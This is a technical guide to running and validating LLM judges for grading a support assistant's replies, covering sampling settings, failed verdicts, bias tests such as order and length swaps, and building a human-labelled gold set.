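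Temperature 0 is still worth using where the model accepts it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the number of changed verdicts by 79% for one small judge and 43% for another. The Feynman experiment is weak evidence of how often a judge's grades would change, because responses with different wording can give the same verdict.

### Seeds and reasoning models

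A seed fixes the starting point of the random draws, so the same token scores lead to the same choices, but it can't correct for differences in the token scores themselves. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes this distinction between randomness in sampling and variation in the serving system. At temperature 0 there is no random draw for a seed to fix. At higher temperatures a seed helps only if the provider accepts one. OpenAI's Responses API doesn't, and Inspect uses that API by default for GPT-5 and later models.

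Many reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't accept a temperature of 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature accepted by that model, whose reasoning is always on. This is probably because developers train and tune these models with random sampling, and because long reasoning can get stuck in repetition when the model always picks the top-scoring token.

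The software between the judge's configuration and the provider may drop or change a setting that the model forbids. Inspect leaves the temperature out of the request and prints a warning when an OpenAI model is reasoning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, ignores the setting for that model. Letta's *Rubric Graders*, the manual for another framework for testing agents, lists 0.0 as the default, but the framework changes it to 1.0 for reasoning models even if the user has asked for 0.0. A configuration file with `temperature: 0` therefore doesn't prove that the judge ran at 0, so the team should record the value in the request that reached the provider.

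Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. With more effort, a judge may notice that the customer mentioned opening the headphones three messages earlier, but it may also find an objection that no person would raise. The default is "medium" for GPT-6.1 Sol and "high" for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI announced a new default of "medium" when it released GPT-5.5. A team that changes the model name but leaves the effort unset may therefore change the effort too.

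The shop could choose a strong model that always reasons, or a smaller one with reasoning off and the temperature at 0. The smaller one will probably be more repeatable but may be less accurate. The team should choose whichever is more accurate, because grading several times can reduce random variation but won't correct a judge that consistently misreads the policy. Even with reasoning off, the judge is instructed by Inspect's defaults to explain its reasoning in writing before giving the grade.

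### Token limits, output formats and prompt versions

A token limit can cut off the judge's reply before it reaches the verdict. Some providers count hidden reasoning towards the limit, so a limit that was more than enough for one judge may be too low for another. The judge probably writes most about long or difficult cases, so those verdicts are the most likely to be missing. The pass rate would then be based mainly on easier cases.

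Switching to a new model can also break the way a judge returns its verdict. To avoid parse failures, Ayyagari made the Claude judges return their verdicts by calling a tool, a function with fixed fields. But Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that force a tool call. Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the instructions instead and requiring any call to match its fields exactly. The judge could still answer in ordinary text, so the team should recount parse failures after such a change.

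Updates can change a framework's built-in prompt (Inspect's defaults have grown by about 150 tokens), so the team should install one exact version and save the full prompt template with the results. A hash of the template, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character, lets others check that they have the same text.

Even with all of this fixed, a deterministic server would still receive a different input on every run because Inspect's markers contain a random code. Without that code, a framework that stores complete verdicts and reuses them for identical prompts would make the judge look perfectly consistent, since a second run would agree with the first on every item. A team whose template has no random code therefore has to turn that cache off before measuring consistency. Removing the code to get identical prompts wouldn't be worthwhile for the shop, which needs the protection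 against fake markers.

### When the judge gives no verdict

A judge call can fail because the request never gets an answer, or because the answer contains no readable verdict. Retrying after a network error is harmless. Retrying after an unreadable answer is reasonable if the team sets the number of attempts in advance, but the team should not retry a verdict because they dislike it.

Frameworks have different retry rules. Inspect retries failed requests according to the model's settings, but prompts the judge only once per verdict. Vally's two retries must fit into ten minutes in total, and it sends the judge up to two reminders to submit a grade in the right form. Letta allows five retries by default and waits two minutes for an answer.

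Under UK AISI's scoring policy, Inspect's `retry_on_error` option may rerun the whole item after a scoring error, including the assistant's reply. The judge then grades a new reply instead of the one that caused the problem. The shop can avoid this by saving the assistant's replies first and grading the saved log. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes another option, `score_on_error`, which grades whatever exists after the assistant's run has crashed and any retries have run out. An unfinished reply could then count as a bad one.

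The rule for calls that still fail can matter more than any of this. Suppose the shop grades 1,000 replies, 30 judge calls fail, and 815 of the other 970 replies pass. Inspect, which leaves out unreadable verdicts, would report 815 out of 970, or 84.0%. Vally and Letta give failed calls a score of zero, which makes it 815 out of 1,000, or 81.5%. (If the 30 failures were network errors that persisted after retries, Inspect would by default stop the run at the first one. If the team had told it to continue, it would leave them out too.)

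Excluding the failures means assuming that the missing replies would have passed at the same rate as the others, or about 25 of the 30. That is plausible if the provider had a short outage, but not if the judge ran out of tokens on the hardest conversations. Scoring them zero means assuming that none would have passed, which is cautious but counts the judge's failures against the assistant. If the judge had no failures next month and the assistant was exactly as good, the score might rise from 81.5% to 84% and look like an improvement.

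If the judge had graded all 1,000 replies, the pass rate would have been between 81.5% and 84.5%, depending on how many of the 30 ungraded replies passed. The shop should rerun the judge on those 30 saved replies. If some still get no grade, it should have somebody read them, and publish the rate without them, the number missing and this range.

The count of failures can also mislead when Inspect grades each item several times. If an item gets one pass and one unreadable verdict, the default average is a pass, and the item counts as scored. The summary would show no missing items, although half of that item's verdicts are missing, so the team should count failures in the individual verdicts.

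### A record to publish with the score

UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises storing the configuration and prompt version with each run. A published record can be short. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, gives each judge one row in a table. The row for its main judge, GPT-5.4, lists the route through OpenRouter to OpenAI with fallbacks off, a temperature of 1.0, reasoning effort "none", a limit of 1,024 output tokens and three exceptions, such as a checking step that ran with more reasoning. For another judge, an open Qwen model, the table shows that the researchers didn't restrict the provider, so readers can tell that the company whose servers produced the verdicts isn't specified. Most published scores wouldn't come with enough detail to show this.

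For the shop's original run, in which all 1,000 calls returned a verdict, the record might look like this:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Judge model | `gpt-6-luna`, called directly at OpenAI, no fallback; same name returned with every reply |
| Time of run | 1 December 2026, 14:05–14:40 UTC |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, reasoning effort "none", no seed |
| Output limit | 1,024 tokens |
| Prompt | Inspect's default template with full conversation; returns criterion v2; policy of 1 October 2026; hash `7c1e09ab` |
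| Framework and parser | Inspect 0.3.285; default pattern, last grade counts |
| Retries | Up to 5 for failed requests, none for unreadable verdicts |
| Caching | No stored verdicts; OpenAI's prompt cache at its default |
| Failed calls | Excluded from the rate; 0 of 1,000 |
| Result | 840 of 1,000 passed (84.0%) |

The shop should keep the full prompt and the traces as well, and give them to anyone who needs to check the score.

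The table leaves out some things that affect these verdicts because no customer of a hosted model can control them. OpenAI decides which chips and software run the model, how many other requests share a batch, what its safety filters block and when to retire the model. The shop also has to rely on OpenAI not to change the model behind an undated name. The record includes the time of the run partly so that, if the score changes next month and the shop has changed nothing, the team can check whether OpenAI announced a change in between.

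To get exactly the same verdicts every time, a team would have to run an open model on its own machine, with code whose results don't depend on batch size, the same chip type and software versions, and a template without random codes. For the shop, grading the replies again and counting how many verdicts change is much cheaper.

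## Testing the judge for instability and bias

Once the shop has recorded the judge's configuration, it can test whether the verdicts change when they shouldn't. The team grades the same reply again, either as is or after changing something unrelated to the returns policy, and counts the verdicts that differ. These tests need few or no human labels, because the team doesn't have to know which verdict is right to know that one is wrong when the judge passes a reply once and fails it the next time.

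| Test | Procedure | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Grade the same items again with stored verdicts turned off | Changed verdicts |
| Order | Show each pair of answers in both orders | Pairs with a different winner |
| Identical answers | Show two copies of one answer as a pair | Verdicts other than a tie |
| Padding | Lengthen replies without adding content | Changed verdicts, by direction |
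| Formatting and wording | Change the layout, or rephrase the reply or the judge prompt | Changed verdicts, by direction |
| Model family | Have judges from two families grade answers from both | Extra passes for a judge's own family |

The repetition test comes first because its result is the baseline for the other tests. If 4% of verdicts change on an exact repeat, a 4% change after padding the answers is no evidence of length bias. The order and identical-answer tests apply only to pairwise judging, which the shop would use to compare versions of its assistant.

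### Grading the same replies again

Suppose the shop has the judge grade its 1,000 saved replies a second time, and 21 passes become fails while 17 fails become passes. The pass rate falls only from 84.0% to 83.6%, but 38 verdicts have changed. The judge's test-retest reliability, the share of items that get the same verdict both times, is 96.2%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two judges that each passed 84% of replies at random would agree on about 73% of them. Researchers therefore often report a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The shop's 96.2% agreement corresponds to an alpha of 0.86, so readers need to know which measure a report uses.

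Studies also define a "flip" in different ways. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict. If a judge prefers one answer in 43 of 50 runs and the other in seven, the flip rate is 14%, although two runs picked at random would disagree about a quarter of the time.

Yagubyan had two small, older judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were near the average. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly 30% of the questions and had a flip rate above 20% on another 28%. Even at temperature 0, where the judges' average flip rates were 2.8% and 7.9%, one question had a flip rate of 50%. At temperature 1, a single score on a ten-point scale had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so answers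 scored 8 and 9 may not differ in quality.

The shop should expect a lower flip rate. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, and the order of the two answers varied at random between runs, which probably caused some of the flips.

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature 0. They had 17 of the judges grade the items of two benchmarks three to five times with caching off. The average alpha was 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, whose items are harder.

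It also helps to compare the judge's explanations across runs. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that check whether a text follows instructions, found that stable verdicts can come with unstable reasoning. The paper's measure of reasoning stability was above 90% when the judges only had to pick out specific items from the text, but fell to about 19% when they had to count words, because their counts varied so much. If the shop's judge fails the headphones reply once for ignoring the exclusion and once for miscounting the days, the second explanation is a warning that its reasoning may be unstable, even though the verdict is the same.

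Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges also starts with repetition. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it recommends that teams check whether a judge scores the same output consistently, compare it with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and use several evaluators instead of one. Google treats large swings between runs as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, so the shop has good reason to read the 38 replies whose verdicts changed. If many involve the same situation, such as a customer who never says whether the box is open, the criterion probably needs another sentence.

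Google also suggests using a separate evaluator for each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. The shop already asks about policy agreement and helpfulness separately.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Repeating a test can't reveal a bias that has the same effect every time. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, regardless of content, it will return the same verdicts whenever it gets the same pairs in the same order, so its test-retest reliability will be perfect. Reversing the order within each pair exposes the bias, because the judge then picks the other answer every time.

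A team can test for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and converting each verdict of "first" or "second" to the answer it refers to. The position flip rate is the share of pairs for which the two converted verdicts differ. The team should also count how often the first position won both times and how often the second did, which shows the direction of the bias.

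A team that chooses a judge by repeatability alone can pick the wrong one, because a repeatable judge may still be swayed by the order of the answers. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability, with an alpha of 0.992. Yet reversing the order of the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was less repeatable, with an alpha of 0.958, but reversing the order changed only 3.8% and 2.2% of its verdicts on the same benchmarks.

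The paper also gives Qwen 3 8B a position bias of 0.192, defined as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. This is hard to reconcile with the flip rate of 18.9%, which without ties could raise the first answer's share to about 59% at most, a bias of 0.09. Ties may have affected the result, since they lower the first answer's share of wins even when a judge is fair. The published figure might also be the gap between the two positions' shares. The flip rate supports the same conclusion and is easier to interpret.

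A judge with a position bias near zero can still give many different verdicts when the answers are reversed. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed after the swap. It was also the least repeatable judge on that benchmark, with an alpha of 0.888, so many of these changes were probably random and favoured neither position. Only the repetition test measures how many verdicts change without a swap.

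### Comparing an answer with itself

A judge that compares two identical answers should declare a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge's preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

In the paper's main experiment, two Qwen models judged 102 such pairs with a neutral prompt and with a strict one, and declared a tie every time. Even with no errors in 102 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%, by the paper's calculation.

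A judge's errors on blank answers should be counted separately. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only texts. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 67%, which would wrongly suggest that the judge is useless on ordinary text. Evaluation code should catch empty replies before they reach the judge.

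A judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on this test, so Usami and colleagues also used pairs in which the benchmark's labels rated one answer better. With the neutral prompt, the two models chose that answer 82% and 87% of the time. With the strict prompt, they chose it only 59% and 79% of the time, although both prompts had done equally well on identical answers. The shop can make such pairs by copying a correct reply and changing "opened headphones can't be returned" to "opened headphones can be returned" in the copy.

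### Padding a reply

To test for length bias, the shop can add pleasantries and repetition to its saved replies without adding any claim about returns. A model can rewrite the replies if someone checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The failed replies matter most, because a reply that falsely promises a refund should still fail when it is longer.

In the invented rerun, 17 of the 160 failed replies passed without any change, so if 40 pass after padding, length probably accounts for about 23 of them.

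Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias is now small, with a value below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They calculated the correlation between the verdicts and the difference in length between existing answers, rather than padding answers. They used one pairwise prompt and switched off or limited reasoning for most of the judges that have it. Longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge might show some correlation. A value near zero for every judge, strong or weak, may mean that the measure wasn't sensitive enough.

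*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) got a different result with pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When Soumik cut off the shorter answer so that it was incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. They could therefore recognise missing content, but some also rewarded extra words. The expansion test is the more relevant of the two for the shop, and its results vary too much between judges for the shop to rely on anyone else's results.

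### Changing the formatting or the wording

Formatting had a larger effect than length on some judges. Soumik found style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) over plain prose. Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04, whereas Norman and colleagues had found 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models Soumik tested, so the size of a known bias depends on the prompt and the measure. Formatting shouldn't affect the shop's scores, because its criterion concerns only whether the reply agrees with the policy. A preference for lists may be reasonable under other criteria, since customers may find numbered steps easier to follow.

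RAND has published an open-source tool that builds such tests automatically, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The user supplies graded outputs and the judge's configuration, and a language model writes altered versions of each output. The verdict should stay the same when the new version only adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the output, or makes it longer or shorter with the same content. In the "label flip" test, the model rewrites the output so that it clearly breaks the rubric, and the verdict should change. A second model can check whether the rewrites made the intended changes, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The tool also sends the judge exact duplicates to measure how repeatable its verdicts are.

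Researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model as judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. The judges did well on yes-or-no questions about harmful content, but much worse on grading school essays from 1 to 6. The paper reports that changes in layout produced the lowest average results on three of the four benchmarks. Most tests used only ten items, so one changed verdict moved the result by ten percentage points.

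The essay results probably make the judges look worse than they are. The tool counted any score other than the expected one as an error, yet GPT-4o's scores were off by only 0.23 points on average. The lowest result for paraphrases was 40%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4o mini's paraphrase of a student's essay may well be better or worse written than the original, so a different score could be correct. The shop's yes-or-no question avoids most of this problem, because a paraphrase either still includes the promise of a refund or doesn't.

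The harness also edits records of AI agents at work. In one test, it planted rule violations in 16 records. Three judges caught 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, caught 11. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before the test could run, so a team shouldn't expect the tool to edit records unsupervised.

The team can reword the judge prompt as well as the reply. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tested two judges on ten questions each, running each prompt 20 times per question. The two prompts' majority verdicts differed in five of the 20 cases. Random variation is unlikely to explain all five, since each verdict was the majority of 20 runs.

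Adding other rules to the prompt can also change how a judge applies a rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) tested judges by having them check a response against one rule, then against a larger set that included it. In one example, an AI had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked against OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

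When the verdicts conflicted, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set of rules, and conflicts became more common as the set grew. Asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but clearer rules did. If the shop adds rules about privacy and delivery times to its returns prompt, the pass rate for returns may rise even if the replies don't change. Grading a few hundred saved replies with both prompts would show whether it does.

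### Grading answers from the judge's own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It matters most when a team compares models from different suppliers. If the shop's old and new assistants both use OpenAI models, an OpenAI judge may favour both equally, so the comparison could still be fair. But if only the old assistant uses an OpenAI model and the new one uses an Anthropic model, the bias would favour the old one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) warn in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that self-preference can distort model comparisons in this way.

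Self-preference is harder to test for than the other biases, because a judge may score its own family's answers higher simply because they are better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o mini preferred the answer labelled A on 21 of 29 questions, and presents this as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o mini had also written the answers labelled A, as the paper acknowledges, so the result could reflect position, self-preference or better answers.

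Adding a second judge can separate some of these explanations. Suppose an OpenAI assistant and an Anthropic assistant answer the same customers. An OpenAI judge passes 86% of the OpenAI assistant's replies and 80% of the Anthropic assistant's, while an Anthropic judge passes 83% and 82%. The OpenAI assistant leads by six points with the first judge and by one point with the second. A real difference in quality should appear with both judges, and a judge that is lenient towards everyone would pass more replies from both assistants. The remaining five-point difference between the leads suggests that at least one judge favours its own model family.

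The comparison can't show which judge is biased. The gap could also arise because one judge is better at spotting the particular mistakes one assistant makes. To settle this, people would have to label the replies on which the judges disagree, which is far less work than labelling all of them. Removing model names from the replies is also sensible, but it won't help if the judge is reacting to a familiar style.

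### What averaging and repetition can fix

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but removes most of the advantage an answer gets from its position. The usual rule is to count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. This rule can't show which answer is better when the judge chose by position. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 60 pairs of different answers that met the same requirements. It chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs, which the rule would correctly count as ties. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same position in 32 pairs but the same answer in 27. The rule would leave those 27 false preferences in place, because they come from the answers' content.

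Repeated grading reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs raised it to 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. It therefore makes sense to grade everything two or three times and add runs only for items with mixed verdicts. These numbers are for temperature 1 and close comparisons, so the shop would probably need fewer runs.

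Repetition would do little for the shop's pass rate, since the 38 changes almost cancelled out. It is more useful when the team acts on individual verdicts, for example by sending failed replies to a developer.

The rule for combining repeated verdicts can change the score. If a judge fails a reply in 70% of runs, a majority of three independent runs will fail it 78% of the time. Requiring all three to fail it lowers that to 34%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a good use of the stricter rule at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its judges monitor millions of messages for rare failures, and initially only 0.6% of their flags were correct. After the company began to require a unanimous fail from repeated runs, chose a judge model for each criterion and softened the rubrics, false alarms fell by 99% and 49% of flags were correct.

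Because MagicSchool made all three changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to repetition alone. Its judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but that doesn't show how many subtle failures they now miss. A unanimity rule would raise the shop's pass rate even if the assistant didn't improve.

These tests can miss a mistake that the judge makes every time. Suppose the shop's policy counts the 30 days from delivery, but the judge counts them from the order date. It would fail some correct replies in every run, regardless of their length or which company's model wrote them. A judge that passed everything would also be perfectly repeatable and unaffected by padding, though it would fail the label-flip test. Real judges can come close to passing everything. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student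 programs. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. The researchers could measure this only because they knew which feedback was correct.

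## Building a gold set of human labels

To find out whether the judge is right, the shop needs its gold set of human-labelled replies. Any mistake in the labels will distort the judge's measured error rates. The shop's procedure could look like this:

1. The returns manager, who already decides disputed cases, has the final say on every label.
2. The manager and an experienced support agent label about 60 older replies and write the labelling guide as they go.
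3. They draw 500 of the 1,000 replies at random and hide the judge's verdicts.
4. The agent labels all 500 as pass or fail, with a short reason for each fail.
5. The manager labels every reply the agent failed, mixed with 50 the agent passed, without seeing the agent's labels.
6. They discuss the replies on which they differ, and store both original labels along with the final one.
7. The team uses the 60 older replies to improve the judge prompt, and the 500 only to measure the judge.

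### Whose judgment counts

The final say should go to the person whose verdict would settle a complaint. The assistant's developers are a poor choice because they know what they meant it to say and would like it to pass. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends three experts if possible, since three pass-or-fail votes always produce a majority. With a single expert, the judge inherits that person's biases. Two experts can tie, but their disagreements reveal problems in the rubric. Two are enough for the shop because the manager can break ties.

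Labellers should answer the same question as the judge. If a labeller fails a reply for being rude even though it states the policy correctly, a judge that scores only accuracy will appear to be wrong when it passes the reply. AI Eval, an evaluation tool for websites built with Drupal, avoids this by storing each label with the quality it measures, according to the project's *Trusting your judges*. A judge of accuracy is then compared only with labels for accuracy.

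Labellers also need the full conversation and the policy that applied at the time. If they can see an order record that the judge can't, some of their disagreements with the judge will come from the missing record. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats the information given to the judge as a source of grading error, separate from the judge itself and the written criteria.

### Criteria change while people grade

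The labelling guide will probably change once people start using it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. In its study, nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build graders for a model that extracted names, such as company names, from tweets. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they worked out many of their criteria by grading.

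Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of most items instead of all. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

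The study was small and assigned participants their task, so criteria may drift less on a team with a written policy. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make.

Drift can make a criterion clearer, but it can also lower the standard to what the model can do. If the shop's assistant often leaves out that customers can't return opened headphones, labellers may get used to the omission and start passing those answers. The manager should therefore review each change to the guide and approve it only if the policy supports it.

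Later tools are designed on the assumption that criteria come partly from the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, which derives scoring rules from examples instead of asking users to write all the rules in advance. A team can get much of the same benefit by labelling a pilot batch before finalising the labelling instructions. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people labelled survey responses in three rounds of 20, discussed every disagreement and revised their instructions after each round. Half of the responses in each round were ones an LLM had put in the rarer category, so that there were enough of them to discuss. The researchers finalised the instructions before anyone labelled the 200 responses used to check the LLM.

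The shop's 60 older replies serve the same purpose. If the guide changes after the pilot, someone must recheck the replies already labelled. The pilot also shows whether labellers can manage the task. Three of EvalGen's users found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while giving a single grade, which is another reason to label one question at a time.

### How many replies to label

The size of the gold set depends on how many failures it must contain, because failures are usually rare. The shop needs them to measure the judge's specificity, which is the share of replies failed by people that the judge also fails. If people would fail 10% of the assistant's replies, the shop has to label about 50 ÷ 0.10 = 500 random replies to find 50 failures. At two minutes each, that takes about 17 hours.

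Suppose the judge caught 35 of the 50 bad replies. Its specificity would be 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.81 by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. The judge could therefore be missing anywhere from about 19% to 44% of bad replies. The 450 good replies give a much more precise estimate of how often it passes good ones.

Popular advice suggests far smaller sets. Chrome for Developers recommends aligning the judge with 30 to 50 expert labels, then running a final test on 15 to 20 new items. If 10% of items fail, that test would contain about two failures. AI Eval calls a judge trusted if it agrees with people on at least 90% of their passes and 90% of their fails, with a minimum of ten of each. A judge that caught nine of ten failures would meet the threshold for fails, although the 95% interval for its specificity would run from 0.60 to 0.98.

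Sets of this size can expose a badly broken prompt. Chrome for Developers also argues that 30 labels from an expert are more useful than 300 from other people. This is probably true for working out what the rubric should say, but not for measuring specificity, because 30 random replies would include only about three failures, however good the expert is.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A team that can't collect 500 labels can label more of the replies that are likely to be failures or to have been misjudged. Disagreement between judges can help identify the misjudged ones. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents act in risky situations, had people check a sample chosen partly by how much five judges agreed. The judges' verdict on whether an action was safe matched the human label on 37 of 38 items when all five agreed, and on 29 of 46 when only a majority did.

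Suppose the shop runs a second judge, from another model family, on the same 1,000 replies. It could then sample each group at a different rate:

| Group | Replies | Labelled | Failed by people | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's judge failed the reply | 160 | 80 | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Shop's judge passed it, second judge failed it | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Both judges passed it | 780 | 260 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
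| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 61 | | 100 |

The 400 labelled replies include 61 failures, whereas 400 random replies would contain about 40. But the labelled replies are no longer representative of the full 1,000. The shop's judge caught 35 of the 61 failures, or 57%, but this figure understates its catch rate because the sample includes every reply the second judge objected to. To correct this, the shop multiplies each group's count by a weight, the number of replies in the group divided by the number labelled. With these weights, the judge caught an estimated 70 of 100 failures.

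Another sampling plan would make the unweighted figure too high. Suppose the shop labelled all 160 replies that its judge failed and 280 of the 840 that it passed, and people found 70 failures in the first group and 10 in the second. The judge would seem to have caught 70 of 80 failures, or 88%. But each labelled reply in the second group represents three, so the 10 failures count as 30, and the estimate is again 70%. *The As-If Machine* warns that selecting items by the LLM's own labels can inflate agreement. Half of its 200 responses were therefore a plain random sample, and it reports agreement on those separately.

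Labelling more of the replies that the judge failed mostly adds failures it caught. Failures it missed are harder to find, and the shop needs to label some replies that both judges passed, because any failures that both missed will be among them. If the shop can label 500 replies, a plain random sample is still the better choice, since it has no weights that someone could forget to apply and the usual interval formulas work.

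### Hiding the judge's verdicts

People who can see the judge's verdict tend to agree with it, especially when they are tired or the case is close. If the agent sees the judge's verdicts on the 500 replies and overlooks five of the 15 failures the judge missed, the gold set would contain 45 failures instead of 50. The judge caught 35 of them, so the judge's specificity would appear to be 0.78 instead of 0.70.

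The same problem arises when a model drafts the labels and people correct them, which Chrome for Developers recommends because it saves time. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When they labelled without the model's suggestions, they took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly. This comparison can't show how much the suggestions influenced them, because it involved only two people and 40 texts, with no written definitions. We would also expect a slight fall in agreement if the suggestions had swayed a few of their labels.

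The shop can use model-drafted labels for the 60 older replies, where a mistake does little harm, but not for the 500. Using a different model for the drafts would help only partly, since two models can overlook the same exception in the policy.

### Mistakes and disagreements among labellers

When failures are rare, a few labelling mistakes can make the judge look much worse than it is. Suppose the agent correctly labels all 50 bad replies but wrongly marks nine of the 450 good ones as fails, an error rate of 2%. If the judge rightly passes eight of those nine, it appears to have caught 36 of 59 failures, and its measured specificity drops from 0.70 to 0.61. The manager can correct most of these mistakes by checking every fail again. Mixing in 50 passes keeps the manager from assuming that every reply is a fail, and gives some idea of how many failures the agent overlooked.

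A team with only one labeller can check that person's consistency by having them relabel some items later, with the old labels hidden. Chrome for Developers suggests relabelling a random 10% after a week. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should measure this self-agreement as well as agreement between people. Its systematic review found that researchers rarely report self-agreement.

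People can contradict their own earlier labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes one person who scored the same AI reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. These were questions of taste, so the shop's labels should be more stable, but the shop would have to check.

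A good judge can agree with a labeller more often than the labeller agrees with themselves. AI Eval is therefore slightly too strict when it treats self-agreement as a ceiling and regards any judge that scores above it as measuring noise in the gold set. If a labeller repeats 80% of their pass-or-fail verdicts and their slips are random, they are wrong about 11% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 89% of their labels. Self-agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the labeller makes every time, so it is more useful to have a second person label the examples than to have the same person label them again.

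More labellers help most with subjective questions. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference ratings needed three or four raters per item for moderate reliability, and that good reliability would cost about nine times as much. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) warns that three to five raters can agree unanimously even when a larger group would be divided. Whether a reply agrees with the returns policy is a narrower question, so paying for nine opinions on each reply would waste the shop's money.

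### Replies with more than one reasonable verdict

Some disagreements remain even after every labeler has read the reply carefully. Suppose the policy says only that opened headphones can't be refunded, and a customer has removed the outer box but not broken the inner seal. Labelers could reasonably pass or fail a reply that promises a refund. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes treating such differences as plausible variation rather than error, because more than one label may be correct.

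Forcing each person to choose one label can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that of 100 replies, 65 are clear passes, 15 are clear fails and 20 could be either. The labellers pass all 20 of the doubtful replies. Judge A gets every clear case right but fails the 20, so it agrees with 80% of the labels. Judge B passes the 20 but also passes ten of the 15 clear fails, so it agrees with 90%. The team would choose B because it passes doubtful replies, as the labellers did, even though it misses two thirds of the clear fails.

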